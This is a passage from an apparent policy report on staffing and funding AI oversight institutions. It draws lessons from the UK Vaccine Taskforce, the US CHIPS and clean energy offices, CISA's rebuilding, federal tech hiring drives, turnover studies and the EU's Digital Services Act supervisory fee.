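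Both had wanted a permanent successor. The Vaccine Taskforce's *VTF Recommendations* (2025), which The BMJ dates to December 2020, proposed a National Vaccines Agency chaired by an experienced industrialist, but the government never created it. By 2024 Dix was no longer sure that the successor had to be an agency. He cared more about having a leader whom vaccine companies and foreign governments would take seriously.

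The government responded that the work had moved elsewhere and would continue. Neil O'Brien, then a health minister, told a House of Commons hearing in November 2022 that a long-term deal with the vaccine maker Moderna would create a "permanent new capability" for Britain. The UK Health Security Agency (2025) wrote in its closing statement to the Inquiry that it now combines the expertise of the taskforce and several other bodies.

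Some of Dix's complaints concern policy more than lost expertise. He was angry that ministers cancelled a contract with the vaccine maker Valneva in September 2021, before its trial was complete, but that was a year before the taskforce closed. He also dated the decline from April 2021, 17 months before the closure. If he is right, the damage began around when the first outside leaders left, and the transfer to another agency came too late to prevent it.

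Dix also said that manufacturers had walked away from Britain because of how the government treated them, but the government's review lists more than £500 million of private investment in vaccine manufacturing since the start of the pandemic. Neither side is neutral, since Dix was defending his own recommendations and the government was reviewing its own work. Andrew Pollard, who led the clinical trials of the Oxford vaccine, was more optimistic about his part of the system. He told the same committee that much of the hospital network for running trials remained, because its staff also do research in normal times.

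Britain clearly kept its ability to buy vaccines, but it is less certain that it kept its ability to choose well among untested ones, which had depended heavily on a few outsiders who came for the emergency. Parliament and the Inquiry were still trying to fill this gap years later. In December 2024 a House of Lords committee called for a "peacetime vaccines taskforce" to keep production teams active, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Science and Technology Committee warns of troubling concerns about UK's capacity*. In April 2026 the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee Britain's preparedness, in her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*.

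### How closely the AI taskforce followed the model

When the UK government created an AI taskforce in 2023, its first announcement described the new body as "modelled on" the Vaccine Taskforce (reprinted in insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, 2023). The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised "the same agility and delegated authority". Both bodies had an investor as their first chair and mixed officials with industry experts. The AI taskforce was also to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*.

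The AI taskforce resembled the Vaccine Taskforce mostly in how it began. It started with £100 million, about a fiftieth of what the Treasury approved for vaccines in July 2020. The Vaccine Taskforce also had less freedom than the phrase "delegated authority" suggests. It had quick access to ministers, but a panel of four ministers made all the key spending decisions on vaccines, including those on every potential deal.

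The tasks also differed, because the Vaccine Taskforce could achieve its first aim by securing one vaccine that worked, whereas AI testers have to start again with each new model. The government seems to have recognised this, because it turned the AI taskforce into an institute about seven months after announcing the taskforce. But the institute still relies on senior specialists with fixed-period approvals, and if Dix's account of the Vaccine Taskforce is right, their departure would do the most damage.

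### The US semiconductor office

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department more than $50 billion to strengthen the American semiconductor industry. The department's CHIPS Program Office, which like the AI testing centre is part of NIST, negotiates awards with companies and checks that they do what they promised. By the end of January 2025 it had awarded up to about $33.7 billion (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General). Companies receive most of the money only when they meet milestones in building and running their factories (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The office therefore needs people who can check those milestones for years after it signs the last contract.

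The US CHIPS Act office lost about 60 people in a little over a week in early 2025. About 20 accepted deferred resignation, which let federal employees resign but stay on the payroll for some months. On Monday 3 March, about 40 probationary employees received dismissal emails at around 2 p.m. and had left by 4 p.m., according to SemiWiki's *US CHIPS Act office lays off about a third of its staff*, a repost of a Reuters report. The office had about 180 people before the cuts if the third in the headline includes both groups, or about 120 if it includes only the dismissals.

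Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk ally leading CHIPS Act office purge* reported that only 14% of the office's original staff remained in April 2025. That figure is doubtful because, according to a reader's comment below the article, the underlying Financial Times report had counted only the probationary employees who kept their jobs.

If the roughly 70 people NIST dismissed that March include the 40 from the semiconductor office, the rest of NIST, including the American AI centre, lost only about 30.

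News reports disagree about how much the cuts hurt contract monitoring. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the dismissed employees had tracked companies' progress and that the office's leaders had tried to dissuade Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from dismissing them. SiliconANGLE reported that the cuts would not have a "major impact" on the teams that did this work. Both could be right if the dismissed employees were a small part of those teams. The reports agree that the negotiators were largely unaffected.

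An office that hires people as each phase of its work begins will probably have its newest staff in the newest phase. By 2025 the semiconductor office was moving from negotiating contracts to supervising them, so a rule that made recent hires the easiest to dismiss may have affected the supervisors most. Such a cut would be political, since the law still required the work and the companies had yet to earn most of the money. The office survived, and NIST (2025) announced a new director, Bill Frauenhofer, in July. The office still appears to be responsible for the contracts, although with fewer people.

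### The US clean energy office

The US Department of Energy set up its Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations in December 2021 to manage large trial projects in areas such as hydrogen and advanced nuclear power. The department had a poor record with projects of this kind. It had spent nearly $472 million on four coal plants with carbon capture that were never built, according to GAO's *Plan Needed to Meet Statutory Requirements for Clean Energy Demonstration Projects* (2026). The new office was meant to prevent similar failures by bringing the department's expertise together.

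The office hired slowly. In August 2024 it had 250 employees and needed 101 more, according to E&E News' *DOE not adequately staffed to oversee clean energy projects*. It reached 285 employees in January 2025, then lost most of them within five months.

| Division | Staff in January 2025 | Staff in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 139 | 14 |
| Contracts and awards | 57 | 19 |
| Business operations | 35 | 5 |
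| Portfolio strategy | 25 | 0 |
| Engagement | 24 | 0 |
| Office of the director | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 285 | 42 |

Most of these people formally chose to leave, with 219 taking deferred resignation, but they chose under pressure. In January the president ordered agencies to pause spending under the law that funded the office, and in February the office told almost all its contractors to stop work. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that by April the department had a proposal to close the office. The Federation of American Scientists also blames the end of remote work for some departures across the department's infrastructure offices. This resembles the early-exit account, with a political threat in place of a grant's end date, although the offer of months of pay will also have tempted people who weren't worried about their jobs.

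The office had committed over $18 billion to about 100 projects. By November 2025 the department had announced that it would terminate 35 of them, worth up to $6.4 billion. It had confirmed that two nuclear projects would continue and was still reviewing the rest.

The staff cuts went much further than the project cuts, though an administration that wants fewer projects does need fewer people to manage them. The office had earlier estimated that it needed 351 people for its expected workload. If staffing needs fall in proportion to the number of projects, the remaining 65 or so would need about 230 people, more than five times as many as the office had.

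GAO's audit shows that work requiring expert judgement suffered more than invoice processing. The office had approved only 6 of 36 sampled invoices within its 30-day limit, but officials said they had cleared the backlog by November. The office also has to decide at the end of each project phase whether to fund the next one, and it had 20 such decisions due between May and August 2025. One recipient submitted its documents in November 2024, got a letter in March telling it to proceed, and was still waiting for the necessary contract change in July.

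The office also lost everyone who carried out independent assessments, which it required for projects with more than $100 million of federal money. Of the 45 recipients GAO surveyed, 42 had lost their project manager. By August 2025 the office had assigned new managers to 34 of the 45 projects, but the new managers each handled more projects and, according to some recipients, had less time for each one.

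Moving the projects elsewhere in the department would solve only part of the problem. Two nuclear projects moved to the Office of Nuclear Energy along with staff who supported them, which is probably the best way to preserve expertise. Other offices that might take over work were also losing staff. The Office of Project Management agreed to take over independent assessments if it got more staff and money, but it had lost about 60% of its own workforce and had not started the assessments by December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* argues that such transfers cannot replace the original office's relationships with companies or its experience of large projects.

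The law still requires the department to manage such projects, whatever happens to the office. Congress gave the department about $21.5 billion that stays available until it spends the money. GAO found that the department had no plan for meeting these duties with so few people, and the department agreed to write one. The 2026 appropriations law directed no money to the office.

### Comparing the money with the duties

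| | Vaccine Taskforce | CHIPS Program Office | Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the money lasts | Vaccine budgets set to 2025 | Most awards payable as factories meet milestones | $21.5 billion available until spent |
| How long the duties last | Buying the first vaccines: about a year; preparing for pandemics: no end | Until the last factory meets its conditions | As long as the law requires a programme |
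| Why capacity shrank | Planned closure | Political cuts | Political cuts |
| Who does the work now | UK Health Security Agency and Office for Life Sciences | The same office, with fewer staff | A much smaller office, and other offices that have also lost staff |

None of these offices shrank because its money ran out, so their histories can't isolate the effect of expiring funds. They do show that long-lasting money does little to protect staff. Congress made much of the clean energy money available indefinitely, but the offices still lost the people who knew how to spend it.

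The three cases are also a biased sample, because they were included for being well known. The Vaccine Taskforce is famous for its success, and the American offices attracted journalists and auditors when they lost staff. A temporary office that did its job, passed its files to a permanent department and closed quietly would be much harder to find. The two American cases are not independent either, since the same administration cut both offices in the same few months. The three cases are therefore weak evidence of how often temporary offices lose expertise.

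### The case for temporary offices

The Vaccine Taskforce is good evidence that temporary offices can be fast. Britain signed with AstraZeneca and Pfizer about three to four months before the EU did. But the United States signed with both companies within days of Britain, and the United States and Canada each reached a deal with Moderna more than three months before Britain did. The emergency also explains much of the speed, because the Prime Minister met officials weekly and companies had huge incentives to cooperate. The taskforce warned in its recommendations that its pace would be difficult to repeat in peacetime.

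Temporary offices can also attract people who would never apply for a permanent government job. Bingham chaired the taskforce for about seven months, and it borrowed manufacturing specialists from industry. Many people at that level might spend part of a year on an urgent problem, though few would leave a business career for a civil service post. The same appeal probably helps AI institutes recruit. But these people leave on schedule even if the work isn't finished.

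The third advantage is that nobody has to pay for an office that is no longer needed. The British government put £127.3 million into a centre in Essex that could have made Covid-19 vaccines, but the centre was not needed for that and moved on to other medicines. In its recommendations, the taskforce also rejected keeping a sterile vaccine plant and its trained workers on standby without constant demand. An office with too little to do may look for new work to justify itself, and its staff will lose their skills anyway if they don't use them.

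This argument depends on skilled people working elsewhere who can return when needed. The taskforce could move quickly because Britain already had researchers, trial nurses and a respected medicines regulator, all with ordinary work between pandemics. Hallett likewise recommends that governments be able to set up specialist taskforces quickly, with a standing panel to monitor preparedness in the meantime.

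AI oversight differs on both points. Companies keep releasing new models, so a permanent team of testers would not sit idle. If a government disbanded the team, most of its testers would probably go to AI companies. They could keep their technical skills up to date there, but they might not be available, or independent enough, to test those companies' products later.

### When a task really ends

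An office's task ends when it has delivered what it was meant to and no new work is arriving. The Vaccine Taskforce came close to that point when Britain had enough doses for its first vaccination campaign. But new variants appeared, the government needed boosters, and it eventually made vaccine supply a permanent function. The semiconductor office's task has a clearer end, because supervision can stop once the last company has met its conditions. Both offices needed their experts well after the biggest deals, when public attention had moved on.

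Some AI work is finite in the same way. A temporary team could build a secure laboratory, investigate one serious incident or write the first version of a testing standard, and then disband with little loss. Testing new models, however, has to continue for as long as companies keep building them. If a government funds a testing office for only three years, models released in the fourth year will still need testing.

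## Workforce surveys, hiring trials and studies of lost expertise

When a government loses its specialists, the harm depends partly on how quickly it can replace them. Recent American attempts have been slow. The US government pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers in 2025 and then set out to recruit 1,000 young engineers, but only about 500 had started by November 2026. Its cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff, and in September 2026 some 250 recruits were still waiting to start. Studies of US procurement offices and Brazilian schools suggest that public services get worse when governments lose experienced staff, but they don't show how much turnover an AI institute could tolerate.

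### How long a post stays empty

GAO took an average of about 103 days to fill its mission-critical posts in fiscal 2024, Government Executive reported. That is a long time in AI, where leading specialists expect to start about a week after applying, according to Britain's civil service regulator. Other agencies may be faster or slower than GAO.

Slow hiring does more harm when people stay only briefly. If each employee stays for *T* days and the post is then empty for *h* days, the share of time that nobody is doing the job is:

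*h* / (*T* + *h*)

If a post stays empty for 103 days between holders, it is vacant about 5% of the time when holders stay five years and about 12% when they stay two. A gap of 170 days would raise the two-year figure to 19%, so a team of 100 two-year posts would have about 81 filled on average.

One advantage of fixed terms is that they give managers more time to find a successor. A manager who knows that an engineer will leave next June can start recruiting in February, whereas a resignation may come with a few weeks' notice. But recruiting early requires money for the successor's salary, which an office whose funding is about to end doesn't have.

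Pay is an obstacle, and governments have mostly dealt with it through exceptions, such as the special allowance at Britain's AI institute. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) planned to make more use of a special hiring programme that lets it pay "market rates", according to a November 2025 staff memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive. In the memo, CISA also promised to consider exempting employees with "deep technical expertise" from its return-to-office policy. Flexible working costs much less than matching an AI company's salary, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who could earn several times as much.

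### Letting specialists judge applicants

Governments can also lose good applicants by assessing them badly. US agencies have often relied on questionnaires in which applicants rate their own skills, and on résumé screening by personnel staff, who may know little about the job. An applicant who claims to be an expert at everything then ranks above one who answers honestly. After months of waiting, the hiring manager may receive a list of weak candidates and hire none of them.

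From 2019 the US Digital Service and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran trials of a different method. Specialists who did the same kind of work helped define the skills the job needed, then read the résumés and interviewed the applicants. Only applicants who passed went on the manager's list. This makes it harder to bluff, because a working security engineer can ask how an applicant would investigate a particular break-in and follow up on a vague answer.

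The main drawback of these assessments is the specialist time they take, which an understaffed team can least spare. Agencies can reduce it by sharing the results. For example, if the same 300 people apply to ten agencies for similar engineering jobs and each assessment takes an hour, the agencies would spend 3,000 hours assessing them separately, but 300 if they did it once and shared the list.

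The US Tech Force, a recruitment drive that began in December 2025, shares candidates among agencies. OPM assesses the applicants and agencies choose from its list, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). An AI institute could use such a list to find good programmers, but it would probably still have to test whether they could design a model evaluation itself, since few other agencies need that skill.

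Better assessment does not shorten delays after an agency has chosen someone. In May 2026 the Tech Force had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work.

### Recruitment drives with an end date

The Biden administration's own hiring drive, the AI Talent Surge, recruited about 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to *US Tech Force* by LawAI, a think tank on law and AI. These recruits were vulnerable when the next administration began to cut jobs. By February 2025 they had served only about four to 16 months, so many would have been probationary employees or on fixed terms. The government lost almost 20,000 technology workers in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). That total doesn't count the surge's recruits separately, so it doesn't show how many of the 250 remained.

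At least one older programme survived the cuts. Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, reported that the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers, graduated its largest class so far in July 2026. LawAI puts the programme's 2024 cohort at 70 fellows. Graduation shows that fellows completed their terms, but not whether the government then kept them, which matters more for its long-term expertise.

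The Tech Force was much more ambitious. It planned a first cohort of 1,000 people on two-year stints, perhaps by the end of March 2026. The number at work rose slowly at first and then quickly, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Tech Force recruits at work | Share of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| May | 10 | 1% |
| June | About 60 | 6% |
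| 17 November | About 500 | 50% |

Federal officials blamed old procedures for hiring problems. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained in June that onboarding recruits took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the programme that approves cloud services for government use, wrote in an August post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. He was temporarily placed on leave after the post. OPM says agencies are "hungry for this talent" and that it will reach its goal.

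About 440 people started between June and mid-November 2026, or roughly 80 to 90 a month. If that pace continues, the government may recruit another 500 by about May 2027. But about 20,000 technology workers left in 2025, or 40 for each of those 500 recruits, and the recruits are mostly at the start of their careers. The comparison is rough, because those who left will have included many people in routine support jobs that the government may not want to refill.

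The late start also means that most current recruits' terms will end at about the same time. Nearly nine in ten of the recruits at work in November arrived after the June count, so their two years will end in the second half of 2028, around the next presidential election. Agencies will have to decide whether to keep them just as the officials who championed the programme may be preparing to leave. A programme that hires 1,000 people a year for two-year terms can have at most 2,000 in post and has to replace half of them each year.

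In June 2026, after the government had lost many of its employees, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, was recommending student job websites, job postings shared by several agencies and technology recruitment programmes. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, pointed out that the Biden administration had used all three.

The Tech Force's ties to industry are a further drawback for AI oversight. Private companies help with its recruitment and training, according to LawAI, and its organisers present later private-sector jobs as one of its attractions. An engineer who tests a company's model while hoping to work there next year has a conflict of interest, though such ties are harmless for someone who repairs a benefits website.

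### Rebuilding the US cybersecurity agency

CISA helps protect federal networks and essential services such as hospitals and water systems from hackers, and is one of the three bodies designing the government's classified hacking tests of AI models. It is a useful case because it lost many specialists quickly and the same administration then tried to replace them.

The agency had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 at its latest reported count, according to MeriTalk, a fall of 28%. Most accounts say the agency lost a third of its staff, and the acting director told Congress in March 2026 that numbers had fallen further during a shutdown of its parent department. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the cuts to the administration's hostility to the agency's work on election security, so expiring funding doesn't explain them.

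In a November 2025 memo to staff, Madhu Gottumukkala, then the agency's acting director, wrote that the cuts had limited its ability to support national security and that about 40% of posts in key mission areas were vacant. He wanted the agency to hire "highly qualified professionals" by the end of September 2026. A manager who wants to hire has a reason to stress the shortage, but he was also criticising the results of his own administration's policy, which makes his account more credible than a similar one from the administration's opponents.

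The parent department approved 329 "mission critical hires" in March 2026, according to *CISA eyes plan for more than 300 new hires* (Doubleday). *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reported that on 9 September, 170 days after the acting director announced the list, about 250 recruits had been through screening and hiring but were still waiting for security clearances. Those recruits were not yet doing the work three weeks before the memo's deadline, though some others on the list may already have started.

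Any AI institute that handles secret information faces the same wait, during which recruits who have passed every technical test may still be unable to run the evaluations they were hired to run.

In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he wanted about 600 new people at CISA, but the administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more posts. The table applies each plan separately to the latest count, assuming nobody else leaves.

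| Plan | Change | Resulting staff | Share of January 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 2,389 | 72% |
| Recruits waiting in September 2026 | +250 | 2,639 | 80% |
| "Mission critical" list of March 2026 | +329 | 2,718 | 82% |
| The secretary's plan | +600 | 2,989 | 91% |
| 2027 budget proposal | About −900 | About 1,490 | 45% |

The last row is a worst case, because the budget counts posts, many of which may already be empty. The other rows are optimistic. If a tenth of the remaining staff, about 240 people, left in an ordinary year, the 250 recruits would do little more than replace them. Mullin also described the agency as "about half-staffed from what we need to be". Taken literally, that means it needs almost 4,800 people, far more than his plan would provide.

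The larger plan also depends on the Senate. Mullin told Congress that rebuilding would take roughly 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director, and that he wanted the director to choose the staff, The Record reported. The agency has had no confirmed director for almost two years. At a hearing on 19 November 2026, the nominee, Michael LoSapio, promised an analysis of the gaps that the cuts had left (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, then planned holds on his nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Holds are objections that can delay a confirmation vote, so they could also delay the hiring of security engineers.

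Much less is known about how the losses affected the agency's work. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that state officials and industry leaders told a senator they had noticed "reduced responsiveness and support". Greig also reports that the agency lost David Stern, the main person behind a scheme for warning organisations about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Such a scheme may depend heavily on one person's contacts, which don't pass to a successor with the job.

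But complaints are a poor measure of harm, and many come from the administration's political opponents. In August 2026 five Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate. They acknowledged in their letter that "little is known" about how the cuts affected the agency's services or whether it was hiring people with the skills it had lost (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). GAO was still deciding whether to investigate. Eighteen months after the first cuts, the public could find out roughly how many people the agency had lost, but not which abilities it had lost as a result.

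### Natural experiments on losing skilled staff

CISA's history, like the AI testing centre's, doesn't show what caused any decline, because the agency also lost money, changed acting directors and faced a surge of AI-assisted attacks. Comparing well-staffed and badly staffed offices doesn't solve this, because a government may give its best people the hardest work, and a skilled office could then have more failures than a mediocre one.

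Researchers can get around this with a natural experiment, in which some offices lose staff for reasons unrelated to the work. They can then compare those offices with others that were similar before the losses.

#### Deaths in US procurement offices

Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied the US federal offices that buy services and construction work. They combined data on the outcomes of individual contracts with data on the competence of each bureau's workforce. To test whether competence affects outcomes, they used the deaths of certain types of employee, which can make a bureau less competent but are unlikely to be caused by the difficulty of its contracts.

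The method, called instrumental variables, works in two steps. The researchers first estimate how much the deaths change competence, then how much they change the results of contracts. In its simplest form, the effect of competence is:

(change in results after a death) / (change in competence after a death)

As an example with invented numbers, if a death lowered a bureau's competence score by 2 points and delayed its contracts by 6 days, each lost point would account for 3 days of delay.

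Decarolis and colleagues found that greater competence substantially reduced delays, cost overruns and contract renegotiations. They describe the effects as economically important and statistically significant. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal the following year.

This is relevant to AI oversight because a procurement official also has to judge a company that knows more about its product than the government does. But the method works only if a death affects contracts solely by making the bureau less competent. Grief and disruption could also slow the work for a while, and the estimate would then overstate how much of the delay came from lost skill.

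An expiring contract should do less harm than a sudden death, because an engineer who knows the leaving date can write notes and train a successor. But when funding ends, most of a team can leave at once, with few colleagues left to fill the gap.

#### Close elections in Brazil

Brazilian mayors have wide influence over who works for local government. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. These towns should be alike on average, so a sudden difference between the two groups after the election is probably due to the change of party. A town that voted out its mayor's party by 30 points, by contrast, may already have had failing schools.

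Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. Let *m* be the incumbent party's vote share minus that of its strongest opponent. The party loses if *m* is below zero and stays in office if *m* is above zero. If *Y* is the average test score, the effect of a change of party is:

(expected *Y* just below *m* = 0) − (expected *Y* just above *m* = 0)

New parties replaced staff across several services, from managers to ordinary employees. An earlier draft reports that this included headteachers and teachers in schools run by the town. Pupils in those schools scored 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th or 48th percentile. That drop is small for one child but considerable across a school system.

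In the same towns, schools that the mayor did not control had no such drop in scores. If a local recession or a change in the population had caused the drop, scores at those schools should have fallen too. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

In a companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, Akhtari and colleagues found that the local workforce grew when a new party took office, so the damage didn't come from a shortage of staff. The share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher than in towns where the same party stayed, and the hiring took place within a few months of the change in party.

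The study can't completely separate lost experience from other effects of a new mayor. The new party may have chosen staff for their loyalty or changed how it ran the schools. Both would affect only the schools it controlled, as would the loss of experienced teachers. The result is therefore firm evidence that a change of party harmed these schools, but somewhat weaker evidence that turnover was the reason.

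Together, the two studies are evidence that complaints about lost expertise are more than nostalgia or self-interest. They also fit the finding that ambulance companies in Mississippi lost more experience through staff turnover than through lack of practice. However, none of this research covers AI testers or teams whose grants had run out.

### Fresh skills and institutional memory

Some turnover is useful, because AI skills go out of date quickly and short posts attract people who wouldn't take a permanent government job. Recruits from AI companies also know how those companies currently build models, and they may question a test that their colleagues no longer examine.

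But new hires can't bring the unwritten knowledge and trust that a team has built up. Senator Mark Warner made this point about CISA in a June 2026 letter, welcoming the new hiring but stressing the "experience, institutional knowledge, and trusted relationships" of career staff (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

A team therefore needs both recent arrivals and people who have stayed. The table shows how turnover affects the balance between them in a team of constant size, assuming everyone is equally likely to leave at the end of each year.

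| Annual turnover | Staff with at least three years in the team |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 15% | 61% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 13% |
| Everyone on a strict two-year term | 0% |

The last two rows have the same average turnover, since a team on two-year terms also replaces half its people each year. But when departures are random, a few people happen to stay longer than two years and can tell the others how the team reached its earlier decisions, while a strict limit makes everyone leave by then. Letting even a tenth of the staff stay longer would give newcomers somebody to ask about those decisions.

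The research doesn't show which row is best for an AI institute. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar testing teams with different rates of turnover and measure the quality of their tests, but there are too few such teams to do this well. A manager who calls 10% healthy and 20% dangerous is relying on experience or guesswork. The right rate probably depends on the size of the team, how well it keeps records and how fast the technology is changing.

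The evidence is more useful about sudden losses. Brazilian schools got worse after new mayors replaced staff within a few months, and CISA's leadership reported that the agency could not fully do its job after losing about a third of its people in a year. An institute that loses 45% of its staff every third year has the same average turnover as one that loses 15% every year, but it is in much more danger because it has to find and train nearly half a team at once, with fewer experienced people to teach them.

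## Ways of funding and staffing oversight so that it lasts

No single arrangement protects an AI institute against expiring funding, expiring contracts and a loss of political support at once. A founding law makes an office harder to abolish, and a compulsory fee gives it an income, but neither ensures that specialists are hired and stay. In 2025, for example, company fees paid for the EU's supervision of large online platforms, but the European Commission spent about €8 million less on staff for this work than planned because it hired people later than expected.

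### A founding law and a long budget

A founding law mainly protects an agency when the government changes. American agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated at any given time as those created by executive action. A law can also require companies to hand over models, which funding alone cannot do, and a government needs a law before it can charge companies a compulsory fee.

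But a law establishing an office doesn't guarantee its funding. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by giving it no money, without repealing its statute. A law can also include an expiry date, as the House bill for the American testing centre does.

A multi-year funding settlement guards against a bad budget year. It lets managers offer longer contracts and order equipment that takes time to arrive. Britain's AI Security Institute is the main example, and ministers have so far added to its funding plan. But the protection shrinks as the plan nears its end. Under a four-year plan, a two-year contract that starts at the beginning of the fourth year is funded for only its first year.

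A rolling settlement would avoid this problem. If the government added a new year to a three-year plan every spring, staff would always have at least two years of planned funding. A later government could stop adding years, but the institute would then have two years to finish its work and hand it over. But long-lasting money gives little protection against a hostile government, as the case of the US clean energy office showed.

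### How the EU charges the companies it supervises

The EU's Digital Services Act has special rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their owners must assess the risks their services create, submit to independent audits and pay the European Commission an annual supervisory fee (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). By the end of August 2026, the Commission had applied these rules to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

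The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how to calculate the fee:

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost next year, including staff, software and outside experts.
2. It divides that cost among the services according to their number of users and how much of the current year they have been under the rules.
3. It caps each company's total at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, meaning its profit, in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group with combined accounts, the group's profit counts.
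4. It adds whatever the capped companies don't pay to the bills of the companies still below their caps.
5. It later compares the estimate with what it really spent, and adjusts a future fee by the difference.

In simplified form, if *C* is the total cost, *U* a service's number of users and *T* its share of the year under the rules, the service's bill before the cap is:

*C* × (*U* × *T*) / (the sum of *U* × *T* for all services)

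The EU reserves this income from companies for supervision, so the European Commission's supervisory work doesn't have to compete with farm subsidies or research grants for it. *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that companies paid €54.8 million in 2025 to cover the following year's costs, all of it by the deadline. The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €42.6 million. It will count the €15.7 million surplus towards its 2027 costs.

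This is strong evidence that a fee can raise the money, but much weaker evidence that it keeps expertise, because most of the jobs it pays for are temporary. The work took the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff in 2025. Of these, 92 were contract agents, the category in which the EU's AI Office is also hiring, and 12 were national experts on loan. Only 34 were officials or "temporary agents", another kind of EU employee.

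The Commission could have afforded more permanent jobs. It puts the average yearly cost of an official or temporary agent at about €238,000, including overheads, and that of a contract agent at about €127,000. Replacing all 92 contract agents with officials at those averages would have added about €10 million, less than the year's surplus. The obstacle was probably the EU's limits on permanent posts or its slow hiring, and charging a fee doesn't change either of them.

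### The 2025 court ruling on the fee

Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and TikTok challenged their first bills, for 2023. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled both decisions setting those bills on 10 September 2025.

The dispute was about how to count users. Companies had used different methods, and some had kept theirs confidential, so the Commission bought estimates from two data firms and applied one method to everyone, which it described in an annex to each company's bill. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method. But it ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, which is a general rule. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting one, and the European Parliament and national governments can block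 it.

The companies didn't get their money back. The judges found no error in the obligation to pay and worried that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to supervise anyone. They therefore kept the annulled bills in force until the Commission replaced them, for at most 12 months after the judgment became final. The court did not decide whether the data firms' estimates were a fair basis for the fee (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*).

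The Commission appealed on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The appeal delayed the deadline, because the 12 months start only when the judgment is final. In February, *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had made the new counting rule a lower priority. By the end of March, companies including Google, Amazon and Zalando had joined the dispute, and the Commission was fighting eleven cases over fees from three years.

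This would hurt a supervisor more slowly than a missed appropriation, because the Commission has kept collecting and spending the fee through more than two years of litigation. But the companies could still win refunds of several years' fees at once, which a small AI institute would find much harder to absorb than the Commission would. A government that copies the fee could avoid this problem by putting the counting method in the law or a formal regulation from the start.

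### What a profit cap would mean for AI developers

Under the EU's cap, a company with €10 billion of net income would pay at most €5 million, and a loss-making company would pay nothing unless it belonged to a profitable group. Meta and TikTok complained that the fee falls on profitable firms but exempts loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*.

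This could matter a great deal for AI because a developer may spend more on computing than it earns for many years. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. If OpenAI makes a loss, it will owe no fee, and the other companies will pay for supervising ChatGPT.

The table applies the same rules to a hypothetical AI regulator that costs €40 million a year and supervises four developers that each have the same number of users.

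| Developer | Net income | Share before the cap | Cap | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 billion | €10 million | €50 million | €35 million |
| B | €10 billion | €10 million | €5 million | €5 million |
| C | Loss | €10 million | €0 | €0 |
| D | Loss | €10 million | €0 | €0 |

The regulator gets its full €40 million, but company A pays almost 90% of it. If A also made a loss the next year, the fee would raise only €5 million. A profit cap works for the Digital Services Act because the companies that pay include some of the most profitable in the world. To raise £60 million a year for Britain's institute, the companies paying would need a combined net income of at least £120 billion.

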